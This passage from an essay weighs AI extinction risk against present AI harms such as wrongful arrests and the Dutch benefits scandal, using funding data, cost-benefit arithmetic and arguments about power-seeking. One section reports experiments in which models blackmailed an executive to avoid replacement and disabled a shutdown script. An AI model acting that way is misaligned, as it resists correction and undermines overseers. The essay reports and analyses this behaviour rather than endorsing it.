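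Legislation is more mixed. In the autumn of 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two AI laws within about two weeks of each other. One requires the largest developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes, and the other makes companion chatbots follow safety rules for children and for users who talk of suicide. The European Union finished its AI Act in 2024, while politicians were talking about extinction, yet the Act restricts police face recognition and puts strict duties on systems that decide who gets public benefits. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties on such high-risk systems. The duties on makers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which include assessing catastrophic risks, had already applied since August.

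Kayser-Bril could cite that order of events to support his argument. But the Commission's stated reasons for delay were that technical standards weren't ready and that European companies needed simpler rules. Industry had lobbied for delay on the same grounds, which have nothing to do with extinction, and companies would have used them anyway.

Some critics have changed their minds. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist well known for debunking exaggerated claims about AI, said in April 2025 that he had been wrong about the distraction argument. He distinguished the effect of extinction talk on individual opinion, which Hoes and Gilardi had studied, from its effect on the coalitions that influence policy. He thought events had not borne out the argument in either case, and that since Biden's order the two coalitions had often benefited from each other despite being unwilling to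 work together. His view carries more weight than the same view from a safety campaigner because it went against what he had argued before.

### What nobody has counted

None of this evidence shows what would have happened if nobody had talked about extinction. Searches, grants and laws on present harms mostly grew after 2023, but so did the use of AI and the number of people it could hurt. If harms tripled while the money to fight them doubled, present victims would be worse off even though funding had grown.

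Ford's two-year grant to DAIR would have run out around August 2025, and its three-year grant to the Algorithmic Justice League around August 2026. Whether foundations renew such grants, and on what scale, would be better evidence of lasting damage than the awards made in the first excited months. The studies also don't count the hours legislators spent on each kind of harm, the amendments they dropped to make room for others, or the stories editors turned down.

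It is hard but possible to measure whether attention to one subject takes help away from another. In 2007 the economists Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg showed that the United States was less likely to send relief after a natural disaster if it happened during the Olympic Games, when the news had less room for it. The Games don't cause natural disasters, so the difference must come from attention, and some victims went without help because another story filled the news.

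Researchers could study AI in a similar way, because the dates of wrongful arrests, lawsuits and benefit scandals have nothing to do with when a famous scientist resigns or a laboratory announces a frightening new model. They could compare harms that came to light in weeks when extinction filled the news with those from quieter weeks, and see which ones led to coverage, an inquiry or a change in the law. The fourteen arrests that Yu and Wessler counted would be too few by themselves, but several hundred cases might be enough to tell whether victims got less help when extinction filled the news.

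## Defending AI safety without counting the far future

Many people who work on AI safety would rather leave future generations out of the argument, and two 2022 posts on the Effective Altruism Forum made the case for doing so. In *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"*, Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, wrote that anyone who sees at least a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in their lifetime has enough reason to make it a priority. He thought longtermism was an unnecessary distraction. In *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, the blogger Scott Alexander argued that AI might kill his readers and everyone they know, so they needn't care about distant descendants to want to prevent that.

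About 8.2 billion people are alive today. A 1% chance of killing all of them amounts to

0.01 × 8.2 billion = 82 million expected deaths,

which is about a third more than the number of people who die each year from all causes. This argument doesn't weigh Angela Lipps against the unborn. She is one of the 8.2 billion, and so is the content moderator in Nairobi.

### What the smaller sum does for present victims

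A donor still needs to know how much of the risk her money would remove. Greaves and MacAskill cautiously put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% over the century and assume that $1 billion would remove a hundredth of that risk. If the catastrophe would kill everyone and only people now alive count, the money saves 82,000 lives in expectation, at about $12,200 each. Bednets save a life for about $4,000, so AI safety is about a third as cost-effective. When 10¹⁴ future lives are included, it is 4,000 times as cost-effective as bednets.

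The result depends on two guesses, the size of the risk and the share of it that money can remove:

| Chance of an AI catastrophe | Cost per life if $1 billion removes 1% of the risk | Cost per life if it removes 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $12,200 | $122,000 |
| 1% | $1,220 | $12,200 |
| 10% | $122 | $1,220 |

On the first assumption about money, AI safety beats bednets if the chance of catastrophe is above roughly 0.3%. On the second, which may be more accurate now that the field has much more funding, the threshold is about 3%. Bednets mostly save young children, who have more years left than the average person, so counting years of life would raise both thresholds by perhaps half. Nanda's 1% falls between the two thresholds.

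Preventing present harms could therefore be a better use of money than AI safety in this comparison. On Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate, $44,000 of AI safety spending outweighed the whole Dutch benefits scandal, even with each recognised parent counted as a death. If the risk is the same but only living people count, outweighing the scandal takes about $530 million. The comparison then depends on how badly the tax authority hurt people and what it would cost to prevent the next scandal.

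Leaving out the far future also changes which disasters look worst. A longtermist thinks killing everyone is far worse than killing 99% of people, because survivors could rebuild. If only the living count, the two are nearly as bad as each other, so nuclear war and engineered pandemics become more important relative to AI. An AI takeover that left people alive and comfortable, but with no say in their own affairs, would not add to the death toll. Alexander thought longtermists and thoughtful people who ignore the far future would seldom disagree in practice. They probably would agree that AI safety deserves some money, but they would probably disagree about how much.

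### What a government should pay

Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* gives the fullest version of the argument. It evaluates public spending on catastrophe prevention with the same cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already use for road safety and clean air. Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and consider a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years.

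Agencies put a price on risk by finding out what people will pay to reduce it. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $7 million to save one of them. Economists call this the value of a statistical life. Shulman and Thornley use $7 million, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, and reason as follows:

1. The package lowers the chance of a global catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points.
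2. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points.
3. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation, worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the benefit comes only after ten years and the government discounts it by 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.
5. About 80% of the years of life saved belong to Americans already alive, so their share is $517 billion.

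The package passes the test even if foreigners and future generations are given no weight. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic. With that reduction, the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are over twenty times the cost.

The first step is the weak point, because nobody has measured the 0.1-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a great many worlds like ours and judge that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. If the true figure were half that, the benefits would fall to $323 billion in the most cautious version of the calculation, and it would fail. The version with the higher value of life and lower discount rate would still pass.

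Of the roughly $320 billion in costs they itemise, about $300 billion is for preventing pandemics and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. On their strictest assumptions, the AI spending would pay for itself if it lowered the decade's risk by about one in 65,000. Someone who puts that risk at 1% only has to believe that $10 billion would eliminate 1/650 of it.

AI safety does better here than it did against bednets because the government's alternatives are more expensive. At $12,200 a life, it is a poor buy for a donor who can save a child for $4,000, but a bargain for a transport department that will spend $7 million. A rich government can afford both to prevent catastrophes and to compensate people it has wronged. But cost-benefit analysis won't show that it should pay the compensation, because the method measures what people would pay to avoid a risk and doesn't separately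 count what a city owes a woman it jailed by mistake.

Shulman and Thornley are sympathetic to longtermism, which makes their criticism that the longtermist argument "overshoots" more telling. A government that acted on the argument might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies, or maintain underground colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilisation. It would fund this by raising taxes and cutting medical care, Social Security and parks, and voters would vote it out of office. Shulman and Thornley recommend that longtermists commit to cost-benefit analysis in politics, and ask the state for extras such as refuges only to the extent that living citizens are willing to pay for them.

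Shulman and Thornley thus accept that strong longtermism, as a guide for governments, would sacrifice the present generation. The commitment they propose would protect that generation. They think a cost-benefit policy would reduce existential risk almost as much as a strongly longtermist one, so longtermists would give up little by making the commitment. It would not bind private donors.

Cost-benefit analysis also doesn't answer Curran's objection to adding up small benefits. The whole package raises each American's chance of surviving the decade by about 1 in 1,800. For someone with 40 years left, that is worth about eight days of life. This is far more than the 13 seconds in the moderator's case, and many people would think it worth spending public money to give 330 million people eight days each. But a contractualist who compares claims in pairs will still say that no one's eight days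 matter as much as the moderator's breakdown.

### How likely is the catastrophe?

A longtermist who has overestimated the risk by a factor of a hundred may still reach the same conclusion, because the future is so large. Someone who counts only the living needs a more accurate estimate, because whether AI safety does more good than bednets then depends on whether the risk is nearer 0.1% or 10%.

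Many experts give high estimates of the risk from AI. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Most were academics without ties to a company. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Franzen disagrees, and is more worried about people using AI to oppress and kill other people.

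The highest risk estimates come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) write that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, the expected outcome is extinction. They also quote Geoffrey Hinton giving a 10% chance on one occasion and more than 50% on another. In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, Olvera (2026) suspects that some people who talk as if doom were nearly certain privately believe the risk is smaller and exaggerate to spur action.

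These numbers are evidence that informed people are worried, but they don't measure the risk itself. Shulman and Thornley note that in an earlier survey, researchers' answers shifted implausibly with small changes in the question's wording. The 2024 question also combined extinction with loss of power, and only extinction belongs in a count of deaths.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, questions the reasoning behind the fear that AI will take power from humanity. Many AI safety writers argue that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more power, so an advanced AI will probably seek power whatever its goal is, and may end up taking it from humanity. This idea is called instrumental convergence. Thorstad separates three claims that people often treat as one: that power would help an agent achieve most goals, that most agents would therefore pursue power,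 and that they would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control. He accepts the first but argues that the case for catastrophe needs the third. He says money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

He then examines two arguments for the third claim. One is that developers will train AI systems on the wrong goals by accident. Stuart Russell imagined a machine that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to test its drugs. Thorstad replies that modern language models understand instructions better than that. He put Russell's case to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which answered that it would not infect anyone because its aim would be to save lives.

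The other argument is a mathematical theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In their model, an agent moves between states, each with some reward, and being shut down is a state that it can never leave. Under most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states, the agent does best by keeping its options open, and so by avoiding shutdown. Thorstad asks what would happen if designers replaced the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can also never leave. Dreamland offers more options than the outside world, so by the same reasoning most agents should choose to go there. Either they would, and the danger has an easy fix, or a clever agent would see that Dreamland is just shutdown under another name, and counting options is a bad way to predict what it will do.

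Thorstad adds that we learn little about an agent by shuffling its values. He would help an old lady across the road rather than rob her, and he doesn't have those values by mere luck, even though most ways of rearranging them would have made him a criminal.

This is a strong criticism of the theorem, but what GPT-4o told him is weak evidence, because a system can give the right answer to a moral question and act differently when it is doing a job. In 2025, a year before Thorstad's paper, Anthropic tested models from several companies as email assistants in a fictional firm. When the emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair, the model often threatened to expose him. Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of runs in one version of the test, and some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was wrong before going ahead. The same year, Palisade Research,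 a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, found that OpenAI's o3 sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down, even when instructed to allow the shutdown.

Both experiments used artificial situations, and blackmailing one executive is very different from taking over the world, so they don't establish Thorstad's third claim. They do show that understanding morality isn't enough to make a system behave morally. His paper also leaves out catastrophes that people cause with AI, for example by using it to design a pathogen, which would also kill people now alive.

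Thorstad writes that if the leading arguments for AI catastrophe are weak, then poverty, global health, climate change and the immediate harms of AI become relatively more attractive priorities. That follows only if weak arguments mean a low probability of catastrophe, and he doesn't give a probability. A reader who lowered her estimate from 10% to 1% after reading Thorstad would still favour AI safety over bednets if $1 billion removed a hundredth of the risk, but not if it removed a thousandth.

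### When the living would gain from speed

Someone who cares only about people alive today may want companies to build superintelligence quickly. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building it to risky surgery for a condition, mostly ageing, that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligent AI could find cures for the diseases that kill them and restore old bodies to youthful health.

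These medical benefits enter his calculation as a lower death rate. The average person has about 40 years left. In rich countries a healthy person in their early twenties has roughly a 0.07% chance of dying in any year. If medicine could keep everyone at that level, life expectancy would be 1 ÷ 0.0007, or about 1,400 years. Suppose that launching superintelligence now has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once. It still raises life expectancy if

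(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. If the new medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%, which is still above the 10 to 20% that Hinton gave for AI taking control.

About 170,000 people die each day, which adds up to 62 million a year, or about 0.76% of everyone alive. If successful AI would prevent nearly all those deaths, waiting a year while researchers make it safer saves lives on balance only if the delay cuts the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.76 percentage points. Removing Nanda's entire 1% risk would justify a delay of about sixteen months. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom put the equivalent delay at over ten million years because he counted everyone who might ever live.

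Bostrom's detailed models allow for people who care less about distant years and for safety research that speeds up or slows down. In these models, the best wait is usually less than a decade, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. For many settings, the best plan is to reach human-level AI quickly, then pause for some months or a few years before releasing it, because researchers will learn most once they have the real system to study. The models overestimate the harm of a short wait because they give everyone the same one-in-40 chance of dying each year. The actual death rate is about a third of that, since most people with 40 years left are unlikely to die soon.

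Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch because they have less to lose if it goes wrong. Giving extra weight to the worst off therefore strengthens the case for speed. This is awkward for people in AI ethics who hold prioritarian values and want companies to slow down. They can answer that the model assumes everybody gets the new medicine. Poorly paid data workers in Kenya have little reason to expect early access to a treatment that adds centuries to a life.

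The formula also adds up years without regard to who gets them, so it can justify killing most people alive today even though it includes only the living. Suppose a launch were certain to kill 96 people in every hundred and give the other four 1,400 years each. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 56, so launching would be the better choice under the formula, though most people would call it mass murder.

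Bostrom introduced a forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* by warning that it leaves out other important factors, and he set aside the analysis that includes future generations. But the paper shows a drawback of Nanda's strategy. Future people are the strongest reason for patience, and an advocate who drops them from the argument may find it harder to defend a long pause.

### Safety advocates against utilitarians

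Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction. In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026), he calls utilitarians at AI companies an "insider threat" to humanity. He argues that total utilitarianism gives no priority to human beings. If AI systems can be conscious, and can produce far more happiness than people can from the same energy, total happiness is greatest when AI gets nearly everything. He cites a paper in which Bostrom and Carl Shulman consider a compromise that gives such beings 99.99% of all resources and humans 0.01%.

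This criticism applies to the largest numbers in the longtermist calculation. In Greaves and MacAskill's largest scenario, a settled galaxy with conscious digital minds, humans make up only about a billionth of the total, so replacing them with happy machines would hardly change the total.

Hendrycks concedes that perhaps none of the people he has in mind would endorse human extinction, but he worries that they might accept some risk of it. If voters decided to keep AI under human control permanently, a utilitarian who thought this would deprive the universe of a vast amount of happiness might be tempted to release an AI that could overrule the voters.

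His evidence that anyone would do this is thin. He lists personal ties between effective altruism and Anthropic's leaders, and cites an estimate by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they expect AI to be morally superior. Critch's estimate is one person's guess about the whole profession, which includes many people who have nothing to do with effective altruism. Shulman is a partial counterexample, since he also co-wrote the argument that present citizens' willingness to pay should limit what longtermists ask of governments. A utilitarian who wants a universe of happy machines also has reason to fear losing control, because an AI with arbitrary goals would be unlikely to make anyone happy. She and Hendrycks would disagree only about an AI that seemed benevolent.

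In November 2026, Williams argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruists have become too close to the companies building AI and are too willing to let machines take over the future. He wants humanists to take the lead instead. His complaint about closeness doesn't depend on Hendrycks's philosophical complaint, because people who hold shares in an AI company have a conflict of interest whatever moral theory they believe.

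Those criticised have answered in different ways. Dario Amodei, whom many regard as a key figure in effective altruism's early days, now denies any link to it, according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). Olvera, a former diplomat who defends the movement, had written in October that AI safety is becoming a separate field, and that many people join it because they care about AI. Most of those she knows work on concrete problems such as computer chips, cybersecurity and export controls. If she is right, Hendrycks's description fits a smaller group than he implies, though that group could still do a lot of harm if it includes the people who train the most powerful models.

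Peter Singer, a philosopher who helped to launch effective altruism, responded to the Trump administration in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (Singer, 2026). He pointed out that the movement has directed $1.4 billion to charities that should save over 340,000 lives. This is an excellent answer to the charge that effective altruists ignore living people, but it doesn't show what a utilitarian at an AI company would do.

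In his 2026 essay, Alexander responds to the suspicion that companies warn of extinction to sell their products or distract from present harms. He argues that independent experts are just as worried, and that company leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies. This is good evidence that the warnings are sincere, but Williams can accept that and still doubt that people who have since tied their careers and fortunes to the industry will try to stop it.

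Hendrycks and Williams share some ground with the AI ethics scholars. Hendrycks quotes Émile Torres and, like Timnit Gebru, objects that a small, unrepresentative group is steering a technology that affects everyone. But Gebru argued in Wired that the fear of extinction is part of the problem, because it draws money and talent into a race to build harmful systems. Hendrycks has that fear himself, and accuses utilitarians of not taking extinction seriously enough. The victims Gebru has in mind are people AI is already hurting, while Hendrycks is mainly trying to protect humanity as a whole.

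They would also want different remedies. Hendrycks suggests that the government might one day block utilitarian influence inside AI companies, and that AI systems should follow something closer to common-sense morality. He favours a theory called Eigenism, which says people should care about others in proportion to how closely they are connected. This explains why parents may put their own children first, and it gives humans a reason not to hand everything to machines. But it also gives an engineer in San Francisco who has never met the moderator in Nairobi, and shares neither her country nor her language, a reason to count her breakdown for less than that of someone closer. Total utilitarianism may let the interests of a larger group outweigh hers, but it counts her breakdown as fully as anyone's.

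## The reply that present harms and catastrophes share causes

Some researchers think the same failures cause AI's present harms and could cause a catastrophe, so nobody has to choose between protecting people now and preventing a catastrophe. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) made an early case for this in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, arguing that it is a mistake to see the two sets of concerns as disconnected. One reason they gave, which Price quotes, is that decisions about a technology now can limit later choices. For example, a country that lets its police use face recognition without rules of evidence will find it harder to impose such rules once thousands of officers rely on the software.

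### The failures they have in common

In *Views on AI aren't binary*, which first appeared in 2023, Bristow and colleagues list competitive pressure, limited accountability and the control problem as root causes that worry both camps. They think progress on one camp's problems will probably also be progress on the other's.

Racing between AI companies, opaque models, weak accountability and concentrated power make both present harms and catastrophes more likely. A company hurrying to release a chatbot before its rival does may skip the tests that would have shown the chatbot encouraging teenagers' suicidal thoughts, and also the tests that would have shown it helping someone design a pathogen. If outsiders can't inspect the model and the law doesn't make the company pay for harm, nobody is likely to correct either omission. If only three or four companies can build such models, customers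 and governments may depend on them too much to object.

Shared causes explain some present harms much better than others. The example works well because it involves a general-purpose product and a commercial race. But the Dutch tax authority had no competitors when it used nationality to help decide which parents to check, and the detective in Fargo wasn't under pressure from a competitor either.

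A shared problem may also need different solutions. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 3,555 papers from AI ethics and AI safety and found that researchers in both fields worry about opaque systems. But those in AI ethics have mostly studied whether people get explanations they can act on, while those in AI safety have mostly traced models' internal workings to monitor and control them. A Dutch parent accused of fraud needed to know what counted against her and where she could appeal, which a map of a neural network's circuits would not have told her.

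Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also had a language model rate how far each paper engaged with the other field and combined the concerns of both. It classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged and only 59 as bridging the two fields. The exact counts are uncertain, because the researchers' own ratings at first agreed only modestly with the model's, and they revised some of theirs after reading its explanations. But the imbalance is so large that moderate errors wouldn't change the conclusion that most researchers work as if the problems were separate. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) proposes shared research programmes and venues as a remedy.

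### From face recognition to permanent tyranny

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, set out an early model of how existing kinds of AI could contribute to an existential catastrophe without anyone building a superintelligence. An existential risk factor, a term they take from Ord, is something that makes such a catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond to it. A war between great powers is the usual example. One of their causal paths begins with the kind of software that led police to Angela Lipps:

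1. Governments adopt face recognition, predictive policing and similar tools. This was already happening in every major region of the world, in democracies as well as autocracies.
2. The law falls behind. Even democracies with strong courts often fail to protect people's rights in their surveillance programmes.
3. Companies supply much of the equipment and make surveillance seem normal. Amazon's doorbell-camera business, Ring, had partnerships with more than 2,000 American police departments.
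4. States gain far more knowledge of their citizens and power over them.
5. A repressive regime uses that power to make itself permanent, which would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived.

The first three steps are well documented, but the last is a very large step. Many repressive regimes have fallen, and this one would have to last indefinitely and leave no free societies elsewhere. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen claim only that surveillance makes the outcome possible, whatever its probability.

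A false match is also an odd starting point for this path, because a tyrant would want software that identifies the right person. The arrest of Lipps is evidence of weak legal protection, but that belongs to the second step.

### Sudden and gradual catastrophes

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, gives a more general account that distinguishes decisive from accumulative existential risks. A decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects, such as a superintelligence seizing the world's resources. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller disruptions that interact and gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

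Kasirzadeh illustrates the second kind with a story set in 2040. Fake videos have made public debate nearly impossible, surveillance has destroyed trust in governments, and automation has put huge numbers of people out of work. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and governments are too busy with their own crises to act together. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, although each problem had looked survivable by itself.

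Wrongful arrests fit this account more naturally. People who have seen the police jail an innocent neighbour because of a computer's output may be less willing to follow official instructions when the power fails.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, as Covid-19 showed. The pandemic supports both sides, because the disruption spread everywhere within weeks but most economies recovered within a few years. She gives no probability for the accumulative path and says only that there is no inherent reason to think it less plausible than the decisive one. That is a good argument for studying the accumulative path, but a funder would need some idea of how likely it is.

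### Remedies that serve both

If present harms and catastrophes share causes, a single remedy may reduce both. Independent auditors can test the same model for biased decisions and for dangerous abilities, as long as the company can't choose what they publish. Incident reports let a regulator see patterns in harms that look like bad luck to each victim, and they can also reveal that a model has evaded its controls.

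Whistleblower protection has equally broad appeal. Timnit Gebru's dispute with Google was largely about present dangers. Swoboda and colleagues recount that in 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning the authorities about safety risks. A law protecting employees who raise concerns about AI could cover both cases.

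Liability does more to prevent present harms than catastrophes. A city or a software company can pay damages for a wrongful arrest, and the prospect of paying gives it a reason to be careful. No company could cover the damages from a global catastrophe, however, and extinction would leave nobody to bring a suit. Courts would have to impose heavy penalties for near misses before liability did as much to prevent catastrophes.

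The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, covers both present harms and catastrophes in one reporting system. Developers can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, and its safety chapter applies to the most powerful general-purpose models. A developer that signs it must report within five days if a model copies its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) out of the company's control. The developer must report within fifteen days if a model is involved in serious harm to someone's health or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, including laws against discrimination.

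The code is less balanced about what developers must look for in advance. They must always assess the risks of mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, but discrimination isn't on that list. The safety chapter also doesn't apply to a specialised face-recognition program or a benefits algorithm like the Dutch one.

### Scope, staff and money

Legislators have to decide which harms a rule covers, and the two camps can disagree about that. California's 2025 law on the largest developers protects employees who warn of a catastrophic risk, which it defines partly as the risk of one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. An engineer who found that a model was helping to jail innocent people one at a time would have to rely on other laws for protection. A lower threshold would protect more present victims,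 but officials would also have to read many more reports to find the one about a dangerous model.

*Whose Safety?* describes a similar boundary in the safety frameworks that AI companies write for themselves. A company typically promises extra safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability with weapons or hacking, or can escape control. *Whose Safety?* notes that most of these frameworks have no such trigger for racial discrimination. The two exceptions are the chipmaker NVIDIA, which has an ethics committee review cases of "unlawful discrimination at scale", and the AI company Cohere, which includes discriminatory outcomes among the harms it covers. So one framework can cover both kinds of harm, but most companies have chosen not to write theirs that way.

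The study also classified 69,290 papers accepted at ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. The share devoted to AI safety rose from 0.5% to 6.4%, but only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. None of the 2,182 safety papers named Black communities. The definitions account for part of this contrast, because the study put each paper in only one category and listed discrimination among the examples that defined ethics. Even so, the growth of safety research has evidently not brought much work on present victims.

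A safeguard can harm some of the people it is meant to protect. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a finding that techniques for reducing toxic language can bias a model against marginalised groups. They recommend studying how such safeguards interact and who bears the harm. But they deliberately set aside cases in which the goals of AI safety and AI ethics exclude each other, so their evidence of common ground can't show that nobody ever has to choose between those goals.

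Bristow and colleagues suggest that governments assign separate concerns to separate teams. This is sensible and would stop one team's work from crowding out another's within the office. But an agency that can afford only twenty inspectors must still decide how many will examine benefits algorithms and how many will test the newest models.

### Does the victim count only as a means?

The appeal to shared causes may persuade a longtermist to pay for audits, but it doesn't necessarily answer the charge that she devalues Lipps. Suppose she says that wrongful arrests matter because they weaken trust, and that weaker trust makes an existential catastrophe more likely. Take Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives. Let the chance of an accumulative collapse be 1%, and suppose that ten million official injustices involving AI together account for a thousandth of that chance.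 If each contributes equally, preventing one saves

10¹⁴ × 0.01 × 0.001 ÷ 10⁷ = 100 lives in expectation.

These invented inputs show how the reasoning works. A hundred lives of 80 years each come to 8,000 years, while Lipps spent about half a year in detention. More than 99.99% of the reason for sparing her therefore concerns other people. The arithmetic that once made her harm look negligible now makes it look very important, but only because of them.

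It would also have strange implications. If the police had kept her arrest secret, public trust would not have suffered, so the case would matter far less. If the publicity led to better laws, her arrest might lower existential risk, and a longtermist who cared only about that risk would have to be glad it happened. AI safety writers already discuss "warning shots", meaning limited disasters that might frighten governments into acting.

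Present victims have little security under Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's model either. They tentatively consider AI's effects on relations between states especially important, because tension between states contributes to five of the six sources of existential risk they identify. Its effects on relations between states and citizens seem "of less concern" to them, because surveillance contributes only to the risk of a stable repressive regime. A funder who followed that ranking would put police surveillance near the bottom of her list. Kasirzadeh adds in a footnote that not all social risks have existential implications, and the argument from shared causes gives no reason to prevent harms that have none.

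The objection has limits. Kant's principle forbids treating people merely as means, so it allows us to notice that helping one person also helps others. Total utilitarians count six months in jail as bad in itself, however much its further effects outweigh it. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen say explicitly that the existential danger comes "over and above" the harm to people now. The objection therefore applies only to someone who offers shared causes as the whole reason for caring about present victims, and these writers don't do that.

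One can also hold that each harm matters in itself and that some remedies happen to prevent both. A wrongful arrest and human extinction are both bad because of what they do to their victims. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) suggest that people with different concerns could cooperate through an "incompletely theorized agreement", an idea from constitutional law in which people support the same rule without agreeing on why. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is one of their examples. A civil-rights lawyer and a longtermist who fears permanent tyranny could support the same limits on police surveillance.

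Stix and Maas warn that such agreements can be brittle, because the partners may not know where their agreement ends. They see the agreements as stopgaps and worry that a badly drafted one will commit everyone only to something vague like "responsible AI". These are real weaknesses, but under such an agreement the lawyer at least doesn't have to pretend that her client matters because of the far future.

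### When the remedies diverge

Suppose a company could eliminate nearly all false matches from its face-recognition software. Fewer innocent people would go to jail, but a repressive government could track its opponents more reliably. Someone who cares about wrongful arrests only as a risk factor for catastrophe should oppose the improvement if it makes permanent tyranny more likely overall. Someone who thinks each harm matters in itself has a reason to correct the errors and a separate reason to restrict what the police may do with the better software. If she can get only the correction, she may still decide against it, but she has to count the innocent people who will go to jail as a result.

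Publishing model weights raises a similar problem. Keeping them secret makes it harder for criminals to misuse a powerful model, and it fits Kasirzadeh's proposal for centralised control of the most advanced AI, along the lines of nuclear non-proliferation. But secrecy also leaves more power with a few companies and governments, which is supposedly one of the causes of both kinds of harm. Kasirzadeh would combine central control with separate bodies that watch for accumulating harms in each sector, which might help. Someone concerned only with existential risk should choose whichever policy reduces it more. Someone who gives present harms independent weight might choose the same policy, but would count the loss to a small firm that depends on an open model as a reason against secrecy, and perhaps as a reason to compensate the firm.

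On the first view, the agency should send its twenty inspectors wherever they reduce existential risk most, which could mean that none of them checks a benefits algorithm. The second view offers no formula for dividing them. Its supporters would still disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and whether many small chances can outweigh one serious harm, and those who think the danger is great might send most of the inspectors to the AI companies. But if the state runs the benefits algorithm, it owes the people it assesses a fair check on its decisions.
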